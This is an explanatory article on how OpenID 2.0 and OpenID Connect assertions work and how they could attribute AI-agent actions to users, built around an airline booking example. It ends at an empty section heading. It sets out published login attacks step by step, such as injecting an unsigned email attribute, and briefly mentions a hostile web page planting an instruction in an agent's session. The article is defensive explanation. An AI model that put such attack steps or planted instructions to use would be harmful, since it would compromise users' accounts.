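# OpenID identity assertions as a way to attribute actions to AI agents and their users

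## Federated login and the question of who acted

In federated login, one online service checks who a person is and other websites accept the result. OpenID is a family of open standards for doing this. The service that does the checking, called an OpenID provider, issues an assertion, which is a statement about the user that is protected against forgery. The receiving website checks the assertion before it lets the user in. These standards were designed for people using web browsers, but AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on websites and other services, now work through the same logins. Researchers and standards bodies are therefore extending the method so that a website can tell which agent sent a request and for whom.

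Suppose an airline's website receives a request from Alice's account to book a seat to Lisbon on 14 March. Alice may have made the request herself, or a company's AI travel agent may have made it for her after she typed that she needed to get to a conference. The two requests can look identical to the airline. If the conference turns out to be in April, somebody has to pay for the change, and the airline will want to know whether Alice or the agent made the original booking and who is responsible for the mistake.

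### The parties to a login

In federated login, Alice clicks a button on the airline's site and her browser moves to a service where she already has an account. She logs in there, and the browser returns to the airline carrying an assertion. The service that logged her in is the identity provider, and the airline, which acts on the assertion, is the relying party. The airline never sees her password, and doesn't have to store and check one itself as it would without federation. The OpenID Foundation's *OpenID Authentication 2.0* (2007) describes its purpose as letting a user prove control of an identifier without giving the website a password, or even an email address.

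The client application is the most confusing party because "client" names a role rather than a kind of program. In OAuth 2.0, a framework for giving one application limited access to a user's account at another, the client is whichever program asks for access. *OpenID Connect Core 1.0 incorporating errata set 2* (Sakimura, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) defines login as a layer on top of OAuth, so the relying party is itself a client. When the airline's website asks the provider to log Alice in, the website is the client. When the travel agent later asks for permission to make bookings in Alice's airline account, the agent is the client and the airline is the service it calls. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, also starts from the observation that an agent calling outside services is a client application, and that the established principles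 for authenticating clients apply to it.

An airline accepts another company's word about its own customer mostly because the parties have agreed to it, though it also no longer has to guard a password. *Common Federation Requirements*, part of the digital identity guidelines from NIST, the US standards institute, requires a trust agreement behind every federated login. The airline trusts the provider to authenticate Alice and report her details accurately, and the provider trusts the airline to use those details only for the purposes it has stated. The agreement can be a formal contract, or Alice can decide on the spot to share her login with a site that her provider has never dealt with. A separate body, called a federation authority, can also vet the members of a group so that they do not have to negotiate in pairs. OpenID 2.0 is one of the looser arrangements, with no central body that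 approves providers or websites. Under any agreement, the two sides still have to learn each other's identifiers and cryptographic keys so that the airline can tell the real provider from an impostor.

The agreement also has to specify where Alice goes when something is wrong. NIST makes the relying party her first point of contact because she may not know that a provider was involved. The agent operator, meaning the company or person that runs the agent's software, has no role in this scheme. NIST notes that the user's browser (the "user agent" in the older sense) is not usually a party to the trust agreement, and an AI agent that controls the browser would seem to be in the same position. If the travel agent books the wrong month, the agreement between the airline and the provider probably does not cover the error.

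### Keys, signatures and copied messages

An assertion often travels through the user's browser, where somebody could alter it or forge one. One safeguard is a message authentication code. The provider and the airline share a secret key. The provider computes a short checksum from the assertion and the key, then sends the assertion and checksum together. The airline repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key. If the checksums match, nobody without the key wrote or changed the assertion.

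The other safeguard is a digital signature. The provider signs the assertion with a private key, which it keeps secret, and publishes a related public key that anyone can use to check the signature. OpenID 2.0 uses shared keys, while OpenID Connect assertions usually carry a public-key signature.

The choice between an authentication code and a signature matters in a dispute. Both holders of a shared key can produce a valid code, so an airline that shows a court an assertion "from the provider" could have made it itself. NIST's *Glossary* lists support for non-repudiation, which is protection against someone falsely denying a transaction, as a property of signatures and not of authentication codes. But the signing key belongs to the provider, so the signature ties the provider to its statement that Alice logged in and is not Alice's own signature on a booking.

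An attacker can copy a genuine message and send it again, and its code or signature will still be valid. To prevent this replay attack, the message needs a nonce, a value that never repeats with the same key. The airline records the nonces it has seen and rejects any message that reuses one. A nonce must be unique but doesn't have to be unpredictable, so a simple counter can work.

The provider also includes an audience restriction, which names the website the assertion is for. Every other website must refuse the assertion. Without this restriction, a dishonest hotel site that received Alice's assertion could present it to the airline and get into her account there. OpenID 2.0 and OpenID Connect differ in the exact checks they prescribe, but both must guard against forged, copied and misdirected assertions.

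### Authentication, authorization and auditability

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes authentication, authorization and auditability. Authentication confirms an identity, and authorization determines what that identity may do. Auditability lets the parties inspect the claims and credentials behind an action and verify that nobody has altered them. For the airline, Alice's login is authentication, and a rule that her agent may spend up to €400 on economy fares is authorization. The airline has auditability if it can retrieve the records three months later and show that they are intact.

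A system can have one of these without the others. Sakimura and colleagues point out that OAuth 2.0 alone cannot show whether a user has authenticated. From OAuth's credential, the access token, the airline can tell that whoever holds it may make bookings on Alice's account, but not whether Alice was present. Conversely, even a flawless login does not show what Alice agreed to let her software buy.

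When an agent acts for a user, there are two identities to confirm. South treats them as separate problems: the service has to authenticate the agent's client software, and somebody has to authenticate the human and record her intent to delegate. Existing login standards cover the human. Sakimura and colleagues define the "End-User" as a "Human participant". NIST allows that a "subject" can in general be a device or a piece of software, but its own guidelines use the word only for natural persons. Under either set of rules, an assertion means that a person logged in, regardless of who or what operates the session afterwards.

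South and colleagues want a third party such as an airline to be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific human user, and that it has the permissions it needs. In their example, a user booking a holiday could paste a credit card number and a budget into the agent's prompt, but would then rely entirely on the model to behave as expected and resist attacks. They would rather have the agent log in to a booking service that already stores the card and can enforce a spending limit. The airline would then know whether software acted and for whom, but who pays if the agent books the wrong month would still depend on contracts and law as well as on credentials.

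### Impersonation and delegation

An agent can use Alice's authority in two ways, which Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *RFC 8693*, an internet standard for swapping one token for another, call impersonation and delegation. In impersonation, the agent acts with credentials that identify only Alice, and within the rights those credentials carry, the airline cannot distinguish the agent from her. In delegation, the agent keeps an identity of its own, and the credentials show both Alice, whose rights are in use, and the agent that is using them. The airline's log would look roughly like this:

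| How the agent acts | Account holder | Acting party | Action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Impersonation | Alice | (blank) | Booked Lisbon, 14 March |
| Delegation | Alice | Travel agent software | Booked Lisbon, 14 March |

If Alice had made the booking by hand, the log would contain the impersonation entry, word for word.

Impersonation here does not imply fraud. Alice may have set up the arrangement knowingly, and Jones and colleagues allow for tight limits on it, such as a credential that works only once. Some parts of the identity system may have information showing that impersonation is happening, but the definition doesn't require this. The word "principal" can also cause confusion. Jones and colleagues use it for any party, so one principal can impersonate another. In discussions of AI agents, the principal is the person or organisation for whom the agent acts, which here is Alice,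 or perhaps her employer if the trip is for work.

South reports that services today often log an agent's call the same way as the user's own, and urges developers to replace impersonation with delegation, so that the log records both who authorised an action and which agent instance performed it. The white paper describes such logs as unambiguous, which is a little too strong, because the entry for the acting party can be no more accurate than the issuer's knowledge of which program it gave the credential to. But even a coarse entry is enough to distinguish the two rows of the table.

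### Attribution and identity binding

Attribution means linking an action to the agent that took it and to the principal behind that agent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader definition that also covers properties of an agent, such as which tools it can access. One component of attribution in that paper is identity binding, which means authenticating an identity and then linking it to an agent instance or to its actions. An ordinary federated login authenticates the identity but doesn't link it to an agent or its actions.

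Binding matters because AI agents are not legal entities, so an airline with a complaint needs a person or a company to take it to. Chan and colleagues compare binding to licence plates, which connect a car to a driver through a registry. The comparison fits all the better because a plate in practice leads to the registered keeper, and the police may still have to ask who was driving. Chan and colleagues add that binding helps even when the person it leads to is not fully responsible. If Alice books for work and her manager reviews what the agent does, the manager and the employer could also bear some responsibility. Binding could also provide evidence that an agent entered a contract on behalf of a particular principal, which the airline would want if Alice disowned the ticket.

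This doesn't require the airline to learn Alice's name. A trusted intermediary could hold it and release it only when there is a legal case, or the airline might learn only that a real person is responsible for the agent. Not every action needs to be linked to an agent, either. Chan and colleagues think linking individual mouse clicks to agents is likely infeasible, and ask whether it would be better to link groups of actions. For an airline, the obvious group is the set of actions that make up a booking.

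The sources seem to disagree about how much today's logins already achieve. Chan and colleagues write that when an agent uses a service that requires the user to log in, its actions are by default attributable to the user. South calls the same situation a "black hole for accountability". Both descriptions of impersonation are fair. The log identifies Alice, or at least her account, which on some services is only a pseudonym. That is often enough to send a bill, but the log does not identify the agent. An airline that sees forty strange bookings in a week cannot tell whether forty customers were careless or one program was faulty.

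The term "the agent" is too imprecise for tracing a fault like that. The model is the trained network that chooses what to do next, and one developer may supply it to thousands of companies. An agent instance is one running copy set up for a particular user, with its own history, memory and tools. Chan and colleagues compare an instance to a running process on a computer, and note that instances may share the same hardware. The operator runs the software, and the principal is whoever it works for. Alice would be both if she ran the agent on her own laptop.

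The wrong month in Alice's booking could come from any of these. A model that confuses March with April will affect many operators' customers. A broken calendar tool affects one operator's customers, and a hostile web page that plants an instruction in one session may affect only one instance. Alice may also have typed the wrong date. A log entry that reads "travel agent software" fits all four cases. According to South, an agent's identity today is often just a client ID, the label an application receives when it registers with a service, and several researchers have proposed agent IDs that would identify the specific instance.

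### From OpenID to OpenID Connect

Brad Fitzpatrick, the creator of the blogging site LiveJournal, developed the first OpenID protocol in May 2005, and LiveJournal soon adopted it for blog comments. The OpenID Foundation formed in June 2007, and OpenID 2.0 became final on 5 December 2007. The foundation credited Microsoft, Sun Microsystems, Verisign and Yahoo! among the contributors. In February 2014 it published OpenID Connect, which builds login on OAuth 2.0 instead of the earlier protocol's own mechanisms. The current text dates from December 2023, and a technically aligned version became an International Telecommunication Union recommendation, *OpenID Connect Core 1.0* (2025), in May 2025. Standards for agents are at a much earlier stage. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) is a draft concept paper from February 2026. It drew over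 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), a conference session that November on what NIST should do next.

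## How OpenID 2.0 assertions are issued and verified

OpenID 2.0 does not require websites to register with providers, so an airline's website can receive a login from a provider it has never dealt with. The website has to find out which provider can vouch for Alice, send her there, and decide whether the response that comes back through her browser is genuine. The website can check an assertion itself or ask the provider to check it, and designers of newer systems still have to choose between these methods.

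### Finding the provider

In OpenID 2.0, Alice's identifier is usually a web address, such as her home page, alice.example. She types it into the airline's login form. The airline's website adds the prefix if it is missing, follows any redirects, and uses the final address as the claimed identifier, meaning the one Alice says is hers.

The website then performs discovery. It looks for a machine-readable file that lists the login services connected with the identifier, and if it finds none, it looks for a link tag in the HTML of Alice's page. Either one gives it the provider's endpoint, the address that accepts OpenID messages. It may also give a second identifier, which the provider uses for Alice. She can therefore use alice.example on every website even though her account at the provider is alice77, and if she changes provider she only has to edit her page.

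Alice can also enter the provider's identifier instead of her own, then choose an identifier at the provider's site. The airline then learns who she claims to be only when it receives the assertion.

Every later step depends on discovery. The OpenID Foundation warns that an attacker who can tamper with discovery can name any provider, and so does not need to impersonate the real one. To prevent this, the standard strongly recommends, but does not require, an encrypted connection (SSL, now TLS) with a certificate from a trusted authority.

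### The request and Alice's approval

The airline can now set up an association with the provider, which is a shared secret key for checking assertions. With or without one, it redirects Alice's browser to the provider with a request. The request normally contains her identifiers, the label of any association, and a return address for the answer. It can also contain a "realm", a pattern of web addresses that the provider should show Alice so that she knows which site sent the request. If the return address lies outside the realm, the provider must send back an error.

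The standard does not prescribe how the provider recognises Alice or obtains her approval. The provider could ask for a password or rely on a cookie from an earlier login, and it may let her automate approval for a realm she trusts. The airline can also request an immediate answer, in which case the provider must not interact with Alice and replies with either an assertion or a notice that it needs her attention.

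A positive assertion is therefore not evidence that Alice clicked on anything that day. The OpenID Foundation acknowledges that if malware has infected the browser or the computer, nobody can know whether the user approved the login. If Alice let an AI travel agent operate her browser, the provider would have the same difficulty telling which of them clicked to approve it.

### What the signature covers

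If the provider is satisfied, it redirects the browser to the return address with a positive assertion, which is a set of named fields. OpenID 2.0 documents call the code that protects these fields a "signature", although it is a message authentication code made with a secret key and not a public-key signature. It must cover the following fields:

| Field | Content in Alice's login |
| --- | --- |
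| op_endpoint | The provider's endpoint |
| return_to | The airline's return address, copied from the request |
| response_nonce | 2026-02-20T09:15:00Zk7Qp2x |
| assoc_handle | The label of the key that protects this assertion |
| claimed_id (if present) | alice.example |
| identity (if present) | The provider's own identifier for Alice |

The last two can be absent because a provider may use the same message to send information that isn't about an identifier. The provider can sign more fields, and it must include a list of all the fields the signature covers.

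To compute the signature, the provider writes each field on that list, in order, as a line of text with its name, a colon and its value. It then computes the signature *s* = HMAC(*k*, *m*) from the secret key *k* and the resulting text *m*. HMAC is a standard way of building an authentication code from a hash function, which reduces any text to a short fingerprint. OpenID 2.0 allows a 160-bit version, HMAC-SHA1, and recommends the 256-bit HMAC-SHA256 where both sides support it.

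None of the required fields identifies the program that operated the browser. The assertion links alice.example to one website at 9:15 on 20 February. When somebody books the seat to Lisbon ten minutes later, the airline attributes the booking to Alice because the airline's own session is still open.

### The four checks

The airline must make four checks before it accepts the assertion. One is that the return_to field matches the address at which the message arrived, including the host and path, and that any parameters in the field appear in the request with the same values. This check is how OpenID 2.0 restricts the audience. The airline must reject an assertion meant for a hotel site because it carries the hotel's return address.

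The airline also checks that the endpoint, both identifiers and the protocol version in the assertion match what it found in discovery. Anyone may run an OpenID provider, and a dishonest one could issue an assertion about alice.example with a valid signature. The airline would reject that assertion because Alice's page lists a different provider. If Alice chose her identifier at the provider, the airline has not yet looked it up and must do so now.

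The nonce check stops replay. Each nonce starts with the time on the provider's clock, followed by any characters needed to make it unique, and the airline should refuse a nonce it has already accepted from the same endpoint. It doesn't have to store nonces forever, because it can use the timestamp to reject assertions past a certain age and delete nonces older than that. The standard doesn't set this age limit. A longer limit requires more storage, while a shorter one rejects honest users whose provider has a slow clock. In the Launchpad bug report *OpenID failed*, a developer describes a five-hour limit and nonces with six random characters after the time. The developer also found a fair number of cases in the server logs where the same response had arrived several times. Only the first copy can pass the nonce check, even if the later ones come from an impatient user's browser rather than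 a thief.

The remaining check is that the signature is correct and covers every required field. An attacker could change any field left out without invalidating the signature.

If all four checks succeed, the airline logs Alice in and should use the claimed identifier as the key to her account record. Large providers sometimes give an abandoned address to a new user. They can then attach a new fragment, the part of a web address after the "#", so that websites can tell the new owner from the old one. Without it, an airline that looks up a two-year-old booking may attribute it to the wrong person.

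### Stateful verification

In stateful verification, the airline checks the signature with a key that the provider created and shared with it beforehand. The provider can send the key directly over an encrypted connection. Otherwise, the two sides use Diffie-Hellman key exchange, which lets two parties arrive at the same secret number even if an eavesdropper hears everything they send each other.

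A toy version uses the public numbers *p* = 23 and *g* = 5. "Mod 23" means the remainder after division by 23.

1. The airline picks a private number, 6, and sends 5⁶ mod 23 = 8.
2. The provider picks a private number, 15, and sends 5¹⁵ mod 23 = 19.
3. The airline computes 19⁶ mod 23 = 2.
4. The provider computes 8¹⁵ mod 23 = 2.

Both get 2 because both have computed 5 to the power (6 × 15), in a different order. The eavesdropper has seen 23, 5, 8 and 19, but needs one of the private numbers to calculate the shared result. With numbers this small, trying every possible private number takes a minute, but the default value of *p* in OpenID 2.0 has 1,024 bits, or more than 300 decimal digits.

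The shared number is not yet the authentication key. The provider puts it through a hash function and combines the result with the key by XOR, an operation that compares two strings bit by bit and writes 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree:

encrypted key = H(*g*^(*x*ₐ*x*ᵦ) mod *p*) XOR authentication key

Here *x*ₐ and *x*ᵦ are the two private numbers and H is the hash function. Suppose the hash of 2 were 10110010 and the authentication key 01101100. The provider would XOR them and send 11011110. The airline, which can also compute the hash of 2, applies XOR again and recovers 01101100. Real keys have 160 or 256 bits. The provider sends the encrypted key with a handle, which labels the association, and a lifetime in seconds, after which the airline must stop using the association.

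Diffie-Hellman protects against an attacker who can only read the messages, but not against one who can also change them. Sun, Hawkey and Beznosov (2012), in *Systematically breaking and fixing OpenID security*, recount an earlier finding that an attacker between the relying party and the provider can carry out a separate exchange with each, then sign assertions in the provider's name. The exchange also takes the provider some computing time, and anyone may request an association and even choose *p* and *g*, so an attacker can try to overload a provider with requests. The OpenID Foundation suggests ordinary rate limits to counter this.

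When Alice's browser delivers an assertion, the airline looks up its stored key for the assertion's handle. It writes out the signed fields in the order the assertion lists them, computes an HMAC over them with that key, and compares the result with the signature it received.

Only an authentication code made with the secret travels with the assertion, and nobody has a practical way to recover the secret from the code. The assertion passes through the user's browser, so if it contained the secret, a user could read it there and forge assertions for any of the provider's other customers. Some popular accounts wrongly say that the secret arrives with the user and the website compares it with its own copy.

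### Stateless verification

A website that cannot store keys safely can ask the provider to verify an assertion. The OpenID Foundation called this "dumb mode" in version 1.1 of the protocol, and used "smart mode" for websites that remember a key. Version 2.0 calls it stateless because the website keeps no key between logins. In discussions of OpenID Connect, "stateless" often describes a website that checks a signed token without asking anyone.

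In this mode the airline sends its request without a handle. The provider creates a private association, a key that it shares with nobody, and signs the assertion with it. When the assertion arrives, the airline copies all of its fields into a new message, changes only the mode field to "check_authentication", and sends it to the provider without going through Alice's browser. The provider recomputes the signature with the same key and replies with is_valid set to "true" or "false". The airline still has to check the return address and the discovered information itself.

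Stateless verification is only as safe as the connection between the airline and the provider, because the provider's reply is not signed. An attacker who controls that connection can answer "true" to every verification request.

The provider must never use a shared association to answer such a request. Suppose that Mallory, an attacker, obtains a valid key by setting up an ordinary association with Alice's provider, which anybody can do. She writes an assertion that alice.example has logged in at the airline, signs it with that key and delivers it from her own browser. The airline has no key under the assertion's handle, so it asks the provider to verify the signature. A provider that ignored this rule would find Mallory's key under that handle, recompute the signature and reply "true". The airline is exposed even if it normally uses stateful verification, because the standard requires it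 to ask the provider about any handle it doesn't recognise.

The OpenID Foundation's *Vulnerability Alert* (2013) reported that some server implementations did not distinguish private from shared associations and verified signatures with either, although the final OpenID 2.0 specification had prohibited this for more than five years.

The provider must also not answer more than once for the same assertion, which it recognises by the nonce. Otherwise Mallory could copy Alice's assertion and present it again at the airline, which has kept no record of the first login, and the provider would confirm it a second time. A minor drawback is that if the provider's answer gets lost, the airline can't ask again and Alice has to start over.

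Both modes are used when a provider wants to retire a shared key, perhaps because the key has expired or leaked. If the airline, unaware of this, sends a request with the old handle, the provider signs the assertion with a private association and puts the old handle in a field named invalidate_handle. The assertion comes through a browser, so an attacker could have added that field to make the airline discard a good key. The airline therefore asks the provider to verify the assertion and includes the field in its request. It should delete the key only if the provider replies that the assertion is valid and repeats the handle.

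### Choosing between the modes

The OpenID Foundation recommends associations wherever a website can manage them. The modes differ as follows:

| | Stateful verification | Stateless verification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the airline stores | Keys, handles, expiry times and recent nonces | Nothing beyond the current login |
| Direct exchanges with the provider | One to set up each association, then none per login | One for every login |
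| If the provider goes offline after issuing the assertion | The airline can still check the signature | The airline cannot complete the login |
| Who guards against replay | The airline | The provider |
| What the provider learns | Which site Alice is visiting | The same, and that the assertion arrived there |

Whichever mode the airline uses, the provider has to be online to log Alice in, so the difference in the third row applies to only a few seconds. In both modes, the provider also learns which site she is visiting from the return address in the request.

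Stored keys can also be stolen. The documentation of a Python library for OpenID advises developers not to store them on a shared server where strangers can read the files, and to use stateless mode if they have nowhere safer to store them. It adds that stateless mode may be slower, puts more load on the provider, and relies on the provider to prevent replay.

Neither mode gives the airline good evidence for a dispute three months later. If the assertion was signed with a shared key, the airline could have written it itself, because it holds the key too. If the provider used a private key, the airline could not have written the assertion, but the provider will confirm it only once and has already done so. The airline then has only its own note that the provider replied "true", and would need the provider's records to back it up.

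### How attackers got past the checks

*Signing Me onto Your Accounts through Facebook and Google* (Wang, Chen and Wang, 2012) examined how websites used these protocols in practice, including sign-on systems from Google, Facebook, PayPal and others. Without access to any source code, the researchers recorded the messages that passed through the browser during logins with two test accounts, then used a program to work out which parts an attacker could read or change. They found eight serious flaws, each of which let an attacker sign in as somebody else. The paper gives no overall failure rate because they looked for flaws in prominent systems rather than surveying a sample.

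The flaw that matters most here involved email addresses. Many websites use an email address as the account name, and they obtained it through Attribute Exchange, an extension that adds profile details to an OpenID assertion. On the airline's website, the attack would go like this:

1. Mallory starts a login with her own account at the provider. The airline's request, which passes through her browser, asks for her first name, last name and email address.
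2. She deletes the email address from the request.
3. The provider authenticates her and returns an assertion with a valid signature over the required fields and her two names.
4. She adds an email field containing Alice's address, which the signature does not cover, and forwards the assertion to the airline.
5. The airline finds the signature valid, reads the email field and opens Alice's account.

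Wang and colleagues used this attack on Smartsheet, a project management site, with Google as the OpenID provider, and gained full control of the victim's account. The four other popular sites they examined, Yahoo! Mail, Zoho, Manymoon and Diigo, were also vulnerable. Part of the cause was OpenID4Java, a widely used library. Its verification function checked that the signature matched the listed fields, but not that the list included the fields the website had requested.

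All four of the standard's checks can succeed in this attack because the signature does not have to cover the email address. The Attribute Exchange specification did not require signed attributes either, as Bradley (2012) told a developer on a mailing list in *AX Security in python-openid*. Google's *Security advisory to websites using OpenID Attribute Exchange* recommended that websites accept attributes only when signed, and the maintainers of OpenID4Java released a fix in April 2011, before the study appeared. The assertion also contained Mallory's real claimed identifier, under a valid signature. If the websites had used that identifier as the account key instead of the email address, as the standard advises, they would have opened Mallory's account.

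A website can misinterpret an attribute even when the provider has signed it. Wang and colleagues found that an attacker could change the type of attribute requested, so that the provider put different data into a field the website treated as an identifier. The online shop Shopgecko, for example, recognised customers by their PayPal ID. The researchers registered a PayPal user whose second address line was the victim's ID, then asked PayPal for the address line in place of the ID. Shopgecko accepted the signed address line as the victim's ID and logged them in.

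The other study does have failure rates. Sun and colleagues tested 132 websites that accepted OpenID, 103 of them from an OpenID directory and 29 from Google's list of the top 1,000 sites:

| What the attacker could do | Share of sites |
| --- | --- |
| Make the victim's browser log in to the site without the victim noticing | 81% |
| Make the victim's browser log in to the attacker's account | 77% |
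| Log in as the victim, after intercepting an assertion | 80% |
| Forge the victim's profile details | 45% |

The last two attacks need more than a malicious web page, for example control of a wireless access point. The 45% figure appears to cover only sites that accepted profile details through an extension. All the figures describe websites in 2012, many of which encrypted little of their traffic, and do not measure the failure rate of logins today.

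Sun and colleagues traced the attacks to the protocol as well as to careless websites. They modelled OpenID 2.0 in a program that searches for sequences of messages that break security goals, and it found ways to break three of the six goals. One flaw is that nothing ties the assertion to the browser that began the login. An attacker who intercepts Alice's assertion before it reaches the airline can present it from another computer, and the assertion will still have the right return address, the right provider, an unused nonce and a valid signature. Encryption prevents that interception but not the attack in the table's second row, where the attacker captures an assertion about their own account in their own browser and plants it in a web page for Alice to visit. She may then book her flight and enter her passport details in the attacker's account.

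The attack in the first row is the most troublesome for attribution. A malicious page makes Alice's browser start a login. Her provider recognises its cookie and may not ask her anything, so the airline receives a true assertion about Alice from her own browser. The page can then send further requests in her name. Sun and colleagues could change the victim's profile this way on two-thirds of the sites. They concluded that a website should put an unguessable token, tied to the user's browser, into both its login form and its request to the provider, and that the provider's signature should cover the token. The airline would then know that the login began on its own page in the same browser, but not whether Alice or a program was operating the browser.

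## OpenID Connect: signed tokens and online checks

OpenID Connect replaces the OpenID 2.0 assertion with an ID token, which the provider normally signs with a private key. The airline can then check the token without sharing a secret with the provider or asking it to confirm each login. Because OpenID Connect builds on OAuth, the login usually also produces an access token, the kind of credential an AI travel agent would use to make bookings. If Alice withdraws the agent's permission before its access token expires, the airline might find out at once or only an hour later, depending on how it checks tokens.

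### How the token reaches the airline

A website with its own server would normally use the authorization code flow, in which the browser carries only a short code and the tokens travel directly between the two servers:

1. The airline redirects Alice's browser to the provider with the airline's client ID, a return address and a random nonce.
2. The provider authenticates Alice, or recognises her from an earlier login, and sends her browser back with a code.
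3. The airline's server sends the code straight to the provider, together with credentials of its own.
4. The provider replies with an ID token and an access token.

A thief who intercepts the code can't exchange it without the airline's credentials. The return address must also exactly match one that the airline has registered with the provider. OpenID Connect added this registration step, which OpenID 2.0 didn't have, but the two servers can complete it automatically.

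### The fields of an ID token

An ID token consists of a header, a set of fields and a signature, separated by full stops. The provider can encrypt the token but doesn't have to, and anyone who holds an unencrypted one can decode and read it. The header of Alice's token gives the signature algorithm and the label of the signing key. Its fields might be:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.example",
  "sub": "70451982",
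  "aud": "airline-web",
  "azp": "airline-web",
  "nonce": "q8Zt4rLwX2",
  "auth_time": 1771572600,
  "iat": 1771578900,
  "exp": 1771579200
}
```

The issuer, iss, is the provider. The subject, sub, is the provider's identifier for Alice, which it must never reassign to anyone else. Another provider could use the same sub for a different person, so the airline should look up Alice's account by iss and sub together. (Some providers give each website a different sub for the same user.) The signature covers every field, so an attacker can't add an unsigned email address as Wang and colleagues did with OpenID 2.0.

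The audience, aud, is the client ID of the airline's website. The authorized party, azp, is the client ID of whoever the provider issued the token to, which in an ordinary login is also the airline. Sakimura and colleagues note that azp occurs in practice only with extensions to the standard, and they encourage software without those extensions to ignore it. An airline that follows this advice would overlook an AI agent recorded in azp, although the field's name suggests that use. Another standard defines a field for that purpose, the actor claim.

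The three times are in seconds since the start of 1970. The provider issued this token (iat) at 9:15 on 20 February 2026, and it expires (exp) at 9:20. The expiry time limits how long the airline may accept the token as a login, but not the airline's own session, which could stay open for days. Alice last authenticated (auth_time) at 7:30, so at 9:15 the provider probably just recognised her browser. If the airline wants a more recent login before it sells a ticket, it can set a maximum age, such as 300 seconds. The provider must then try to authenticate Alice again if her last login is older, and must include auth_time in the token.

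In OpenID 2.0 the provider created the nonce, but in OpenID Connect the client does. The airline can store a random value in a cookie in Alice's browser and send a hash of that value as the nonce. The provider copies the nonce unchanged into the signed token, and the airline compares it with a hash of the cookie's value. If an attacker plants a response from their own login in Alice's browser, the two will not match. Sun and colleagues proposed a similar remedy. However, the nonce is optional in the code flow, so some websites may lack this protection.

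The optional acr field describes how strong the authentication was. A value of "0" means that the provider has no confidence that the same person is actually there. Sakimura and colleagues advise against using such a login to authorize access to anything of monetary value, which would include a flight to Lisbon.

### Validation with the provider's published keys

The provider publishes a list of its public keys at a fixed web address. The airline downloads the list and picks the key whose label appears in the token's header. If it doesn't recognise the label, it downloads the list again, so the provider can introduce a new key without notifying every website.

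The default algorithm, RS256, uses RSA signatures. The provider hashes the header and fields to get a number *h*, and computes the signature *s* = *h*^*d* mod *n* with its private exponent *d*. The airline knows only the public numbers *n* and *e*, and checks that *s*^*e* mod *n* = *h*. A toy version has *n* = 33, *e* = 3 and *d* = 7, and a token whose hash is 4:

1. The provider computes 4⁷ mod 33 = 16 and attaches 16 to the token.
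2. The airline computes 16³ mod 33 = 4, which matches its own hash of the token.

The airline would need the number 7 to forge a signature, which it could find by factoring 33 into 3 × 11. In practice, *n* has at least 2,048 bits, and the provider pads the hash to that length before signing.

After the signature, the airline has to check the fields:

- iss exactly matches the identifier of the provider it meant to use.
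- aud includes the airline's own client ID and no other audience that it doesn't trust.
- The current time is before exp, give or take a few minutes for inaccurate clocks.
- nonce equals the value the airline sent, if it sent one.
- auth_time is recent enough, if the airline asked for it.

Apart from the occasional download of keys, the airline can do all of this without contacting the provider.

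### When the connection can replace the signature

In the code flow, the airline may skip the signature check. It receives the ID token over a direct TLS connection and has checked the server's certificate, so it knows where the token came from. In *Basic*, an entry in the OpenID developers' issue tracker, Lodderstedt proposed dropping the check in this case to make websites simpler to build. A token that travels through a browser still needs the signature check, and the airline has to validate the token's fields either way.

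In a later discussion, *ID token signature validation*, one participant defended the exception by arguing that the provider's keys also arrive over TLS. An attacker who could defeat TLS could supply false keys along with the false token, and the signature check would succeed. This argument is mostly right about the login, although an airline that had saved the real keys the day before would still catch the forgery.

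The argument does not cover later disputes. In the same discussion, Aaron Parecki agreed that a baseline profile should not require the check, but acknowledged that non-repudiation was a good reason to make it. If the airline may have to show the token to a court in May, it should check the signature in February. OpenID Connect also permits unsigned ID tokens in the code flow if the client asked for them at registration, and an unsigned token is useless as evidence.

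### Why the two tokens have different audiences

Suppose Alice now signs in to the travel agent through the same provider and lets it book flights for her. This time the travel agent is the client. It receives an ID token with its own client ID as the audience, because it is the party that needs to check whether Alice has logged in. It also receives an access token to present to the airline's booking service. That service should be the access token's audience, and the client doesn't need to understand the token's contents. Authelia's *OpenID Connect 1.0 Nuances*, part of the documentation for a login server, gives an example in which the ID token's audience is a client ID and the access token's authorized audience is a web address.

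If the agent sent the ID token to the booking service instead, the service should refuse it, because its audience is the travel agent.

The opposite mistake is to treat an access token as a login. Alice might give a dishonest photo app an access token for her profile at the provider. The app's owner could then insert that token into a login at the airline's website. If the website used the token to fetch Alice's profile and took that as proof that she was present, the owner would get into her account there. An ID token prevents this because its audience is a particular client. It can also contain at_hash, the first half of a hash of the access token, which lets the client check that the two tokens belong together.

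Access tokens need an audience for the same reason that login assertions do. Sakimura and colleagues recommend restricting both the audience and the permissions, but OAuth doesn't specify a format for access tokens. Some are signed texts like ID tokens, and others are random strings that only the issuer can interpret.

### Introspection and the meaning of "stateless"

If the token is a random string, the airline can check it by introspection, which *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) defines. The booking service sends the token to the authorization server that issued it, and the server replies whether the token is active. If it is, the reply can also include the token's permissions, its expiry time, the user who authorized it and the client ID of the program that requested it. The client ID identifies the travel agent's software, but not which instance of it. If the token is inactive,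 the server should not give a reason. The booking service has to authenticate itself to the server, because otherwise an attacker could submit guesses until one was valid.

In OpenID 2.0, a "stateless" website contacts the provider to check every login. The word now usually has the opposite meaning and describes a service that checks signed tokens without contacting anyone. Such a service keeps the issuer's public keys but no record of individual tokens.

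| Method | What it checks | What the airline keeps | Calls to the issuer | Usual label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stored shared key (OpenID 2.0) | Login assertions | A secret key for each provider, recent nonces | One to set up each key | Stateful |
| Call to the provider (OpenID 2.0) | Login assertions | Nothing between logins | One for every login | Stateless |
| Local verification | ID tokens, signed access tokens | Public keys | Occasional downloads of keys | Stateless |
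| Introspection | Access tokens of any format | Its own credentials, perhaps recent replies | One for every request, or fewer if it saves replies | No settled label |

Introspection resembles the call to the provider in OpenID 2.0, but that provider confirms only once that it produced a signature. An authorization server can answer thousands of queries about whether the same access token is still valid, and the answer changes when Alice withdraws her permission.

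### The delay after Alice withdraws permission

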